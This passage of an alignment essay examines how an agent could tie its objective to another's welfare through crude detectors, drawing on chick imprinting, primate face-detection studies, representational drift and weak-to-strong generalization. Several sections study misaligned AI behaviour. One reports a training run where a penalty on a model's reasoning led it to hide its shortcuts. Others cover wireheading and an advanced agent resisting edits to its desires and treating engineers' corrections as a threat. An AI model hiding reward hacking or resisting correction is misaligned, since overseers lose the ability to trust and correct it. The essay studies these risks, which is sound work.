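The sum of all three detectors correlates more strongly with welfare than with smiling. Any two detectors correlate at 0.56² = 0.3136, so the sum has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.3136 = 4.88 and a standard deviation of 2.21. Its correlation with welfare is 3 × 0.56 / 2.21 = 0.76. Smiling correlates at 0.8 with its own detector and at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392 with each of the other two, so its correlation with the sum is 1.584 / 2.21 = 0.72.

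But A may also have learned a concept of B looking pleased, which we can treat as the sum of the three cues. The sum has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.49 = 5.94 and a standard deviation of 2.44. Its correlation with the summed detectors is 0.8 × 5.94 / (2.44 × 2.21) = 0.88, well above the correlation for welfare.

| Number of cues | Match with B's welfare | Match with a single cue | Match with "B looks pleased" |
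|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Extra cues stop A from mistaking a smile for welfare, but never from mistaking the appearance of being pleased for it. The detectors respond to welfare only through the cues, so a concept made up of exactly those cues will always fit the detectors' output better than the concept of welfare does.

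If the cues were independent, this would matter less as more cues were added. Looking pleased correlates with welfare at 0.86 when there are three cues and at 0.95 when there are ten. But if the cues all follow what B chooses to show, and what B shows correlates with its welfare at 0.8, then adding detectors can't raise welfare's score above 0.8, while the score for "B is showing pleasure" approaches 1. All these correlations also apply only while A isn't trying to change how B looks, and they could break down once A had a reason to.

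A signal that doesn't come from B's display alone could help. One example is Byrnes's transient empathetic simulation, in which A faintly feels what it thinks B feels. Suppose this signal correlates with B's welfare at 0.56, as each detector does, and its errors are unrelated to the detectors' errors.

| Learned concept | Match with the three detectors | Match with A's echoed feeling |
|---|---|---|
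| B's welfare | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| B looks pleased | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| How A would feel in B's place | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Whether the echo helps depends on how the matching rule combines it with the detectors. If the rule adds the scores, then with these numbers one of the two wrong concepts beats welfare whatever weight the echo gets. A rule that judged each concept by the lower of its two scores would choose welfare, at 0.56. Even that rule would fail if A had a single concept combining B's looks with A's own reaction.

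### Learning cats from a bad cat detector

Cannell raised a similar worry in a discussion with Byrnes. He imagined using a crude cat detector to label pictures, perhaps 20% of which show cats, and then using those labels to train an accurate detector. He doubted that this would work without further help.

A crude cat detector flags 80% of cats and 20% of everything else. Given 1,000 pictures, 200 of them of cats, it flags 160 cats and 160 other things, so half of its "cat" labels are wrong. This may not matter if the false alarms are random. A learner that can already sort pictures into kinds will find that the detector flags 80% of one kind and about 20% of every other, so cats will stand out. But if the false alarms are all dogs, and there are 160 dogs, the detector flags every dog and only 80% of the cats. The learner would then match the detector's labels better by concluding that "cat"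 means dog.

To solve this, Cannell proposes using the cortex's own model of what the world looks like. The learned circuit would respond only to things that the crude detector would probably flag and that also resemble the examples from the critical period. A stuffed animal that would trigger the crude detector might then not trigger the learned circuit, even if the learner had never seen one, because it would be too unlike those examples. He adds that evolution could then adjust the crude detector to take advantage of this.

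The remedy works against impostors that the learner first meets after the critical period. It helps much less with impostors present from the start, since a dog that the learner saw every day during that period is as familiar as a cat. B's welfare falls into this harder case, because polite smiles are common in most homes.

### Why Byrnes separates the detector from the learner

Byrnes suggested where in the brain the matching might happen. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes, would calculate whether what the animal sees fits a crude innate pattern. Its output would indirectly reach part of the amygdala, where it would serve as the training signal for a learned model. That model's input would be mostly high-level visual information from the inferotemporal cortex, where the brain represents objects. The model's output and the superior colliculus's output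 would then both go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, possibly to the same neurons.

Cannell thought this was a straightforward way to implement his idea, but asked why the detector couldn't be in the amygdala as well. Byrnes answered that the visual signals reaching the amygdala have all passed through at least one stage of locally random wiring. A learner can still use these signals because it learns which inputs are useful, but a fixed detector needs the meaning of each input to be set in advance. A learner also benefits from having many adjustable settings, whereas a fixed detector shouldn't have any, because nothing could correct them during life.

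His other reason is evolutionary. He considers the amygdala part cortex and part striatum, both of which he thinks are for learning. The colliculus is apparently related to a circuit that makes amphioxus, a small fish-like animal, swim away when a shadow falls on it.

If his arrangement is correct, experiments should show that the detector works in animals that have had no chance to learn, and that damage to the learner leaves the innate preference intact.

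### Chicks and newborn babies

Newly hatched chicks meet the first prediction. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, hatched 40 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone, so that none had ever seen a face. On the chicks' second day, the researchers placed each one in a runway with a picture of a woman's face at one end and, at the other, a scrambled version with the same colours and mix of fine and coarse detail. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first, and 11 went to the scrambled picture. The researchers also showed such pairs to 13 human babies between one and five days old, who spent 78% of their looking time on the face.

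Rosa Salva and colleagues explain this with a theory that closely resembles proxy matching. An innate mechanism called CONSPEC responds to something like three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. It directs the young animal's attention to faces, and a second mechanism called CONLERN then learns what particular individuals look like.

Evidence for the second prediction comes from imprinting, the process by which a chick becomes attached to something it sees early in life. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews experiments in which researchers damaged a forebrain region that chicks need for imprinting. Chicks trained to follow a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it completely. Chicks trained on a stuffed junglefowl, which resembles the ancestor of the domestic chicken, lost only part of theirs. The remaining attraction apparently comes from a predisposition,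 independent of the damaged region, to approach things with a head and neck like a hen's.

Chicks also learn more about their mother than the predisposition specifies. In one experiment that McCabe describes, chicks saw the side and the back of a hen, either in quick succession or much further apart in time. Those that saw the views in quick succession took longer to learn to tell them apart, as if they had classed them together. Grouping views like this would let a chick follow its mother when it can't see her face. The result supports Cannell's view that the learner's own grouping can make the final concept better than the detector that started it.

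The detector is crude. McCabe notes that chicks with no visual experience will also approach a stuffed duck or a polecat, which eats chickens. In the laboratory, chicks will imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays. As little as 15 minutes of exposure is enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, although the attachment is stronger to objects that chicks approach spontaneously.

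In Cannell's account, the learned circuit eventually replaces the detector, but this doesn't seem to happen in a chick's first few days. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained chicks on either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed junglefowl. Ten minutes after training, the box-trained chicks preferred the box more strongly than the fowl-trained chicks preferred the fowl. By the next day, this advantage had disappeared. Some chicks then trained on the other object. A day later, those that had started with the fowl still directed 67% of their running towards it, whereas those that had started with the box had no preference.

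Cherepov and colleagues think the innate predisposition was still developing and gradually overrode the attachment to the box. Such a lasting influence helps a chick that has imprinted on the wrong thing. It could likewise help A correct a bad match, but it would also pull a good match back towards smiles.

Imprinting is also easier than finding a concept of B's welfare, which A can't see. The chick needs a concept of a particular visible object, and the detector responds to part of that object.

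Psychologists disagree about how specific the babies' preference is. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes evidence that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, perhaps because the part of the retina that views the upper visual field is more sensitive. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that neither chicks nor newborn babies show a general preference for top-heavy patterns. They also recorded neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons responded strongly to a simple face-like pattern and much less when it was upside down or asymmetric.

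Proxy matching could work even if the detector responded to any top-heavy pattern rather than only to faces, as long as faces were the most common top-heavy things a baby saw.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

A detector can't select a concept that the animal has had no chance to learn. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested what happens to the concept when the experience is missing by hand-raising macaques without letting them see a face of any kind. According to Harvard Medical School's *Face Value*, the carers wore welding masks for a year while they bottle-fed the monkeys, played with them and cuddled them.

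Adult macaques normally have face patches, regions of the temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. Brain scans showed that the deprived monkeys had none, though they had the usual regions for other categories, including hands and bodies, which they had seen every day. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that the face patches never became as strong as in other monkeys, even after the deprived animals began to see faces, so there may be a critical period for forming them.

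Deprivation may not have removed every ability to process faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience* cites an earlier experiment by Sugita, in which face-deprived monkeys could still tell faces apart. An artificial neural network trained on pictures without faces also developed a face module, though a weaker one. General experience of objects may therefore provide some of what a face concept needs.

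The monkeys' behaviour is harder to reconcile with an innate detector. As Kobylkov and Vallortigara note, normally raised monkeys looked at faces before they had face patches, but the deprived monkeys showed no interest in faces. Arcaro and colleagues took this as evidence that looking at faces isn't innate. In their 2019 review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone go further and argue that face processing develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex, with no programme of its own.

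Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest instead that a separate detector exists early in life, and that a long period without faces disrupts the development it is supposed to guide. Both explanations fit the scans, because nobody tested the deprived monkeys' interest in faces in their first days. If the disruption theory is right, the matching can't be delayed as long as it seems. An A that grew up without other agents during its critical period might never connect its objective to their welfare, however many it met later.

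### Whether the colliculus can detect faces without the cortex

Because learning determines what neurons in the visual cortex represent, Byrnes expects the innate detector to use visual information that bypasses the cortex. The superior colliculus looked like a good candidate, since it receives signals directly from the retina. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports that 216 of the 605 neurons recorded there responded to visual patterns. Of the patterns tested, three dark blobs on a bright oval produced the fastest responses.

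Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful test in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, published in *Neuron* in 2024. They showed two macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. The categories had matching contrast, size and coarseness of detail. Within 60 milliseconds, about half of the 222 recorded neurons distinguished between categories, and almost all of these responded most to faces. At that point, the neurons' activity was enough for a classifier to separate faces from other things with 80% accuracy. Face patches in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds.

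The early signal contained little detail. The classifier could tell an upright face from an inverted one only 59% of the time using activity between 40 and 80 milliseconds, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then used a drug to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and the visual cortex. They expected a detector fed directly by the retina to keep working, but the colliculus neurons lost nearly all their visual responses. No known connection runs from the relay to the colliculus in primates, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the signals must travel through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive them.

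A published reply, *Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input from the primary visual cortex?*, suggested that silencing the relay might have hidden a direct route that still worked. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side allows the opposite colliculus to suppress the colliculus on the damaged side, and silencing the relay might have had the same effect. The reply also cited blindsight, the ability of some people and animals to respond to visual stimuli after losing the primary visual cortex, which suggests that the colliculus can contribute to detecting faces without that cortex.

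Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, tested the Sprague explanation by silencing the opposite colliculus as well, but the visual responses didn't return. With only the relay silenced, the average response of 115 neurons had fallen from 43.3 spikes per second to 0.8. Neurons in the colliculus still fired normally before eye movements, so the drug hadn't shut them down. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct route best, produced no stronger responses than still ones. Silencing the part of the primary visual cortex that covered the whole stimulus reduced responses by 95%.

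This is strong evidence against the Sprague explanation. The blindsight question remains open, because Katz and colleagues silenced brain areas only briefly, and blindsight may depend on connections that strengthen over weeks or months after an injury. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* reports eye movements after V1 damage that are consistent with a major role for the colliculus.

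The result is a problem for Byrnes's account but does not refute it. The detector could take its input from the primary visual cortex, which has a map of the visual field from birth, so the location of its signals is more predictable than in the inferotemporal cortex. Yu and colleagues built a simple computer model of this area and found that its output could be used to separate faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy, whereas a model of the relay did much worse. But their classifier learned from labelled pictures, so the study shows that the information is available to a learner without explaining how genes could specify the right connections.

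The monkeys were also adults, with years of experience seeing faces. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, Vlad Ayzenberg, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the research, says that the same finding in newborn monkeys would have settled the debate about development. Without such recordings, we can't tell whether signals from the colliculus train the cortex to recognize faces or the reverse happened earlier in life. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) did find that the colliculus influences the cortex, which is the direction Byrnes needs. In *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, they report that neurons in a face patch became less selective for faces when the colliculus was silenced.

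A face detector can show A that somebody is there, but not how they feel. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a detector for B's welfare. Within about 50 milliseconds, 10–15% of the recorded colliculus neurons responded differently to different facial expressions, and most of these responded most strongly to threat or fear. Such a signal could help A learn that B is frightened. But a threatening face is mainly a warning about what B may do to A, and neither expression would indicate that B was happy.

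### A machine that learned hands and gaze from movement

A simple built-in cue can teach a machine a more difficult concept. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a model that learned to find hands by watching videos of people, without any labels. Hands are hard to define by appearance because they change shape and often take up only a small part of the picture. The model's built-in cue was a "mover" event, in which something moving touches something still and makes it move or change. In everyday scenes, the moving thing is usually a hand.

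Each mover event gave the model an example of what a hand looks like. From these examples it learned to recognise hands by their appearance and by their position relative to the rest of the body, so it could also find hands that weren't moving anything, which the original cue would have missed.

The model then used the same events to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the moment of contact provides a picture of a face and the direction in which that person is probably looking. From these examples, the model learned to estimate gaze direction in new pictures, where nobody was touching anything.

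Learning to detect gaze is a step towards learning about minds, since gaze helps to reveal what someone is attending to and may want. But Ullman's model doesn't address the hardest part of the A-and-B problem, which is that a rival concept, "B looks pleased", fits the rough signal better than B's welfare does. His model avoids this problem because the direction of a person's eyes is visible in the picture, and no other concept fits mover events better than a hand does.

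### Strong models with weak teachers

Modern language models offer a test with much richer concepts. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published experiments on what they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and used those labels to train a much larger model. The small model served as the crude detector, and the large one had already learned a great deal from its general training.

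They measured how much of the gap between the two models the large one recovered:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model achieves with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Larger student models were also less likely than smaller ones to repeat their teacher's mistakes, although all were trained to imitate it. This favours Cannell's argument, because it suggests that the labels mostly pointed to a concept the student already had.

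The students still copied some of the teacher's errors. With more training, their accuracy could rise and then fall as they began to fit those errors, which is a good reason to end a critical period early. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when the teacher disagreed. With that term, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

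The results were much worse on the task closest to B's wants, which was predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Training it on the conversations first, without any preference labels, helped somewhat, which fits Cannell's suggestion that a learner needs a good model of the material as well as the labels.

A 2024 theorem by Moses Charikar and colleagues relates the student's improvement to its failure to copy. Write $p$ for the teacher's labels, $g$ for what the student learns and $v$ for the truth, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two of them. Under certain conditions,

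$$d(g,v) \le d(p,v) - d(g,p).$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. If the student is flexible enough to reproduce every label, $d(g,p) = 0$ and the theorem guarantees no improvement. The theorem requires that the student finds the best fit among its available readouts, that any mixture of two available readouts is also available, and that one available readout gives the truth. A linear readout from a network that represents B's welfare could meet these conditions.

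Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic about people supervising stronger models. The students may have found their small teachers' mistakes hard to predict, whereas a very capable model trained on human text may know exactly how people judge things, including when they are wrong. It would then already have a concept of "what the labeller will say", which fits the labels perfectly. This concept is to human labels what "B looks pleased" is to A's detectors, and collecting more labels from the same people would only strengthen the match.

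## Whether the connection survives further learning

Suppose the first match succeeds, so A's objective reads the pattern that tracks B's welfare rather than B's smile. The connection can still fail in two ways as A keeps learning, perhaps for years. The network may change until the pattern no longer tracks B's welfare, even without any pressure to distort the readout. The objective may also distort the representation, because it rewards a high reading, which A can get without improving B's life.

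### When the concept turns away from the readout

Neuroscientists use the term *representational drift* for change over time in which activity pattern stands for a given concept. Its effect on a frozen readout is easy to calculate. Suppose B's welfare $v$ appears in A's activity along a direction $d_t$ of length 1, and the readout $w$ points where that direction pointed at the time of matching. If the angle between them is now $\varphi$, the welfare signal that gets through is

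$$w^{\top}(v\,d_t) = v\cos\varphi.$$

The signal falls to 87% of its original strength at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees its sign flips, so at 120 degrees the objective would reward A for B's misery.

A weaker signal matters if the objective also contains A's own empowerment, because halving the signal halves the weight of concern for B relative to empowerment. Without such a competing term, the weaker signal might not matter much, since halving every score leaves A's ranking of plans unchanged. Other concepts can also turn towards the readout as welfare turns away. If welfare is at 60 degrees to the readout and B's smile is at 30, the reading contains 0.5 of welfare and 0.87 of the smile, so A now mostly wants B to smile.

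How fast the signal fades depends on how the concept moves. If it turns 5 degrees the same way at each update, half the signal is gone after 12 updates. If each turn is in a new random direction, losing half the signal takes about 180 updates on average in a large network.

### Freezing the readout or training it

A frozen readout becomes less accurate as A's representation of the concept changes, so the designer might keep training it on the proxy detector. The readout would then keep tracking the neurons that currently carry the concept, but it would also learn the detector's errors, such as mistaking a polite smile for happiness. If the detector correlates with B's welfare at 0.56, a readout flexible enough to copy the detector will also end up at about 0.56 with continued training. If A's activity varies equally in all directions, a frozen readout that starts out perfect does better than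 the retrained one until the concept has rotated by about 56 degrees, and increasingly worse as the concept rotates further.

A critical period relies on the concept settling before the training stops. A reader of Byrnes's account of the gosling doubted that it would, arguing that three hours is too short to learn how a mother sounds and smells, and that a parent's own child changes a great deal as it grows, so a useful detector would have to keep learning. The reader added that the learned concepts might change even faster than the things they represent.

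Byrnes isn't sure that drift is a serious problem in brains. If it is, he is slightly sceptical of any direct solution, because the detector has no independent source of truth to learn from. He imagines a rule that trains the detector to be 100% confident whenever it is more than 95% confident that the mother is present. The rule might keep the detector pointing at the real mother, or it might slowly go wrong until the detector fired at patterns in noise. The goose might also switch to another mechanism as it grew up, such as a wish to be near familiar geese.

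Continual supervision works well when the supervisor is reliable, as A's own body is in Byrnes's theory of social instincts. The body keeps correcting the predictor for pain, and because A reads B's pain through the same connections, that reading is corrected too. But this lasts only while A uses one concept for both kinds of pain. If A's model later separates "pain I am in" from "pain someone else is in", the body will keep the predictor attached to the first.

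The remaining option is to search again at intervals. If the concept turns steadily by 5 degrees a week, engineers who refit their probe every six weeks will never lose more than about 13% of the signal. They need good labels each time, and A must still let them inspect it. A frozen copy of the network, like the one Goodfire's probes read, would avoid drift but would never learn anything new about B.

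### Readouts in drifting brains

Animals seem to tolerate a good deal of drift in neural tuning. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to guide movement, in mice that had learned to run a virtual maze. The mice's behaviour was stable, but an earlier study of the same data had found that 60% of the neurons tuned to a particular place changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within a month.

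A linear readout fitted to one day's activity could locate the mouse to within about 47 centimetres, compared with about 150 for guessing. It became less accurate the further the test day was from the day it was fitted. But Rule and colleagues found single readouts that worked tolerably over many days, better than they would have if the drift were purely random. When they let the weights change by roughly 12–25% per session, the readout was as accurate as one fitted afresh each day. A simple error-correcting rule could change the weights enough to follow the drift.

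However, that rule used the mouse's true position, and A has no such information about B. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) examines how well a readout can work without it. The simulated readout learns what each neuron represents on the first day and receives no correct answers after that. On each later day, it updates what each neuron is taken to represent, choosing the assignment that best explains which neurons fire together without departing too far from the previous day's. Correlations alone would not be enough, because the neurons could swap roles and produce the same overall pattern. Using each neuron's history to identify it is a way around the reordering problem that makes a fixed address fail.

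The adaptive readout stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance. But it built each day's estimate on the last, so its errors could compound until it failed too. It lasted longer with more neurons, since the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of neurons. It also did better when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, because a large jump is easier to tell from noise. In recordings from mice, Micou and O'Leary attributed about 74% of the change in the parietal cortex to sudden jumps, and about 58% in the visual cortex, where drift is slower. They regard this comparison as preliminary. They also suggest that artificial networks might be easier to read over time if training concentrated its changes in a few units.

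An adaptive readout uses only neural activity, so it can't always distinguish a change in the code from a change in the world. If A's welfare pattern becomes less active over several weeks, B may be unhappy, or the concept may have moved to other neurons. If the readout wrongly attributed the drop to a change in the code, it would correct for it and fail to register B's unhappiness.

Researchers still disagree about why codes drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews theories in which connections keep changing after the animal has mastered a task, for example because storing new memories partly overwrites old ones. The model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* can produce drift without any change in connections. Neurons become more or less excitable, so individual cells drop in and out of the code, but the code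 stays stable across the population as a whole.

Byrnes points out that adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, and infers that pointers to concepts stay basically stable after early childhood. This is encouraging, though a memory could also stay intelligible because the brain keeps updating its pointers. A's concept of what B wants should also change as A comes to understand B better, and the mouse experiments don't cover this kind of change. A position in a maze means the same thing on every day of the experiment, and Micou and O'Leary define drift to exclude changes that learning explains.

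### Carrying a readout into a new model

Engineers have an advantage over brains, which is that they can keep the old network. They can show the old A and the new A the same scenes and look for a matrix $\Psi$ that turns the new activity into the old:

$$\min_{\Psi}\; \sum_i \big\lVert \Psi h_i^{\text{new}} - h_i^{\text{old}} \big\rVert^2.$$

The old readout $w$ then becomes $\Psi^{\top}w$ in the new network, and nobody has to label a single scene. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition for an exact translation. An ontology here is a function that lists how strongly each feature is present in a course of events. If $\lambda$ is one ontology and $\hat\lambda$ another, a linear ontology translation is a linear function $\Psi$ with

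$$\Psi \circ \hat\lambda = \lambda.$$

The translation from new features to old ones exists only if every old feature is a weighted sum of new ones. Grant transferred a number between networks trained to count, which suggests that something close to this can hold for a simple variable, even when the networks arrange their features differently.

Engineers can also follow a feature through training with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads several saved copies of a network at once. It learns one shared list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each copy, so engineers can see when the feature for "B is happy" first appears and how its direction changes. They can't be sure from this that the feature still means the same thing.

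Translation reproduces the old readout's mistakes. If the old A classified polite smiles as happiness, a faithful translation will too, however well the new A distinguishes the two. A translation that always refers back to the old network therefore loses the main benefit of binding the objective to a learned concept.

Larger changes in A's model can cause an ontological crisis, in which the goal no longer refers to anything. Peter de Blanc proposed a general approach in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A programmer writes down one ontology by hand, defines a utility function on it, and uses a systematic procedure to translate that function into the other ontologies the agent might adopt. In practice the translation would happen before anyone switched the agent on. The simplest case has two ontologies: $O_0$, which the utility function refers to, and $O_1$,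 which the agent now believes to be more accurate.

When each ontology is a set of states with rules for what follows from what, one can match each new state to the old states that behave most like it. If $P(x\mid y)$ is how far new state $y$ behaves like old state $x$, the new utility is an average of the old ones:

$$U_1(y) = \sum_{x \in O_0} P(x\mid y)\,U_0(x).$$

Suppose A's old model has only two states for B, pleased (worth 1) and displeased (worth 0). A pleased B asks for another game 90% of the time and a displeased B 10%. The new model adds a state in which B is tired but being kind, and in that state B asks for another game half the time. The translation treats this as an even mixture of the two old states and values it at 0.5, which seems reasonable. The new model also has a state in which B is hooked on the game and hates it, but asks for another 90% of the time. The translation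 values this state at 1, because the old model did not distinguish compulsion from pleasure.

At the other extreme, if every new state resembles all the old ones equally, the new states all get the same score and A no longer prefers any of them to the others. De Blanc didn't claim to have solved the problem and hoped others would work on it.

People's values mostly survive such upheavals. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests this is because everything we value belongs to high-level models. Physicists can revise their account of matter without affecting anyone's love for a friend, since nobody defined the friend in terms of particles. The survey leaves open what should happen when the high-level model itself changes radically. A could learn that B is made of cells and still care about B as before. But if A came to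 see B as several conflicting drives, it would be less clear which of them "what B wants" referred to.

Cannell accepts that an agent has to update its utility function along with its world model to avoid an ontological crisis. He thinks people face and cope with a version of this problem, since changes to their understanding invalidate habits they formed under the old one. But in a discussion on LessWrong he added that the update isn't automatic unless the system has already learned a procedure for locating the concepts its utility function needs. He called this the core problem of alignment for deep learning. On this view, A needs a way of matching that it can repeat, not just a single match in childhood, and the repeated matches will be no better than the signal that guides them.

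### Wishful thinking

The second threat begins as soon as A uses the readout to choose between plans, even if the readout stays perfectly attached. Suppose each reading is B's true welfare plus an independent error, and both have mean zero and equal variance. A plan that scores 4 will deliver 2 on average, because high scores tend to include positive errors. *Embedded Agency* calls this regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure. A can discount its readings to allow for the error, but discounting changes which plan it picks only if some readings are noisier than others, and A has to know which ones.

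The damage is worse if the objective can also change how A sees the world. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes imagines a brain that finds ocean views rewarding and trains its visual system to get more reward. It would learn to see the ocean wherever it looked. He argues that the brain's sensory areas should instead learn by prediction, so that if they wrongly perceive an ocean, the error is corrected as soon as the next glance contradicts it.

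He later preferred the example of a school report. Seeing a row of top grades is rewarding, but the innate circuits that produce the reward can't read, so they depend on the cortex's interpretation of the report. If the part of the cortex that interprets the report learned whatever brought more reward, it would learn to see top grades on every report. A's readout of B's welfare has the same problem, because the objective gets information about B only through A's world model.

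A small calculation shows where the distortion would be greatest. Suppose the evidence suggests that B's welfare is $v$, with strength $k$, and training chooses A's estimate $m$ to minimise

$$k\,(m-v)^2 - \lambda m,$$

where the first term punishes bad predictions and the second rewards a happy B. The minimum is at $m = v + \lambda/2k$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, strong evidence ($k=4$) raises the estimate by only 0.05, but weak evidence ($k=0.5$) raises it by 0.4. A would see a frown for what it was and be far too cheerful about a polite smile. It would then have a reason to keep the evidence weak, for example by not asking B how the day had gone.

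Byrnes found some anatomical support for his claim. The basal ganglia, which are central to learning from reward, send signals to the frontal lobe, where the brain makes plans, and mostly not to the sensory areas. The inferotemporal cortex is an exception, and he has since restricted his claim to low-level processing. He also looked at studies that report reward signals in the visual cortex, and concluded that the signals could be side effects of attention, because animals look more closely at things that bring rewards. He describes this review as quick, and warns that he may no longer endorse everything in the post.

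Cannell disagreed, replying that a system that learned to see imaginary oceans would be a broken implementation of reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Atari agent learned both to see and to play from the game score alone, with the training signal passing back to the first visual layer. In his view, the reward for a good report would likewise improve the cortex's ability to read reports.

Byrnes answered that the Atari score comes from the game, so the agent can't raise it by misreading the screen. A deluded Atari agent falls into the snake pit, and training then favours versions that see better, but an animal that dies doesn't get another try. Cannell's argument is sound where something outside the agent checks the result. A has no such check, because it can wrongly believe for years that B is content and may never face any consequences.

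The objective should therefore train A's plans but not its picture of B, which engineers can arrange by blocking the training signal before it reaches that picture. A can still choose what to look at, so some self-deception remains possible, as it is for people who avoid a suffering friend.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which was meant only as a source of information. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from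 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run and not part of a production model. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The case concerns text the model wrote rather than its internal activity, but training against internal readouts can degrade them too.

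### Wireheading

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal and neglects what the signal was supposed to measure. For A, this would mean forcing the readout to a high value without helping B.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of its environment, which was one early remedy. The paper responds to an argument that agents will tamper with their own observations if their utility depends on what they observe. If A wanted to see smiles, for example, it could paint one on the inside of its visor. If A's objective instead referred to its model of B, painting the visor would gain it nothing, because the model would still represent B as sad. But the objective is then only as trustworthy as the model, so this remedy works only if A's model doesn't learn from reward.

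Whether the connection survives also depends on which utility function A uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that score a future by the utility function they will have then from agents that score it by the one they have now. An agent that uses its future utility function can do well by adopting a goal that is easy to satisfy. If A uses its current one, it would judge a future bad if it no longer cared about B and B suffered.

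Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent would mostly be of the second kind. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent that plans according to its desires, while a simple learning rule keeps updating those desires to match the rewards it actually receives. Such an agent wants the things its desires refer to, and the reward signal is only one thing it might come to want. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, where the agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. Nearly everyone has something like the weak drive, but hardly anyone has the strong one.

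He gives several reasons why even the weak drive might not develop. The learning rule tends to give credit to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal comes slightly too late to get that credit. The rule may also favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas about one's own brain. Whichever concept predicts the reward first also tends to keep the credit. For example, a child learns that sweets are rewarding, and only years later that certain brain signals are involved. By then the sweets already predict the reward, so it is no longer unexpected and the child doesn't start to crave the signals.

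The last reason would protect A's connection to "B is happy" if that was the first concept to predict A's reward. It would equally protect a connection to "B is smiling" if that came first, so a bad match would be as hard to remove as a good one. Byrnes also suggests that engineers could find the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and hold its value at neutral. Doing so requires the same tools as finding the concept of B's welfare.

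An agent that understands its own learning rule may also try to interfere with it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually stopped him from loving his children. By default, he expects an advanced agent to resist edits to its desires. So an A that truly cared about B would have its own reason to maintain the connection, but if the connection were slightly wrong, A would defend it anyway and see the engineers' next search as a threat.

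### Why A would keep learning about B

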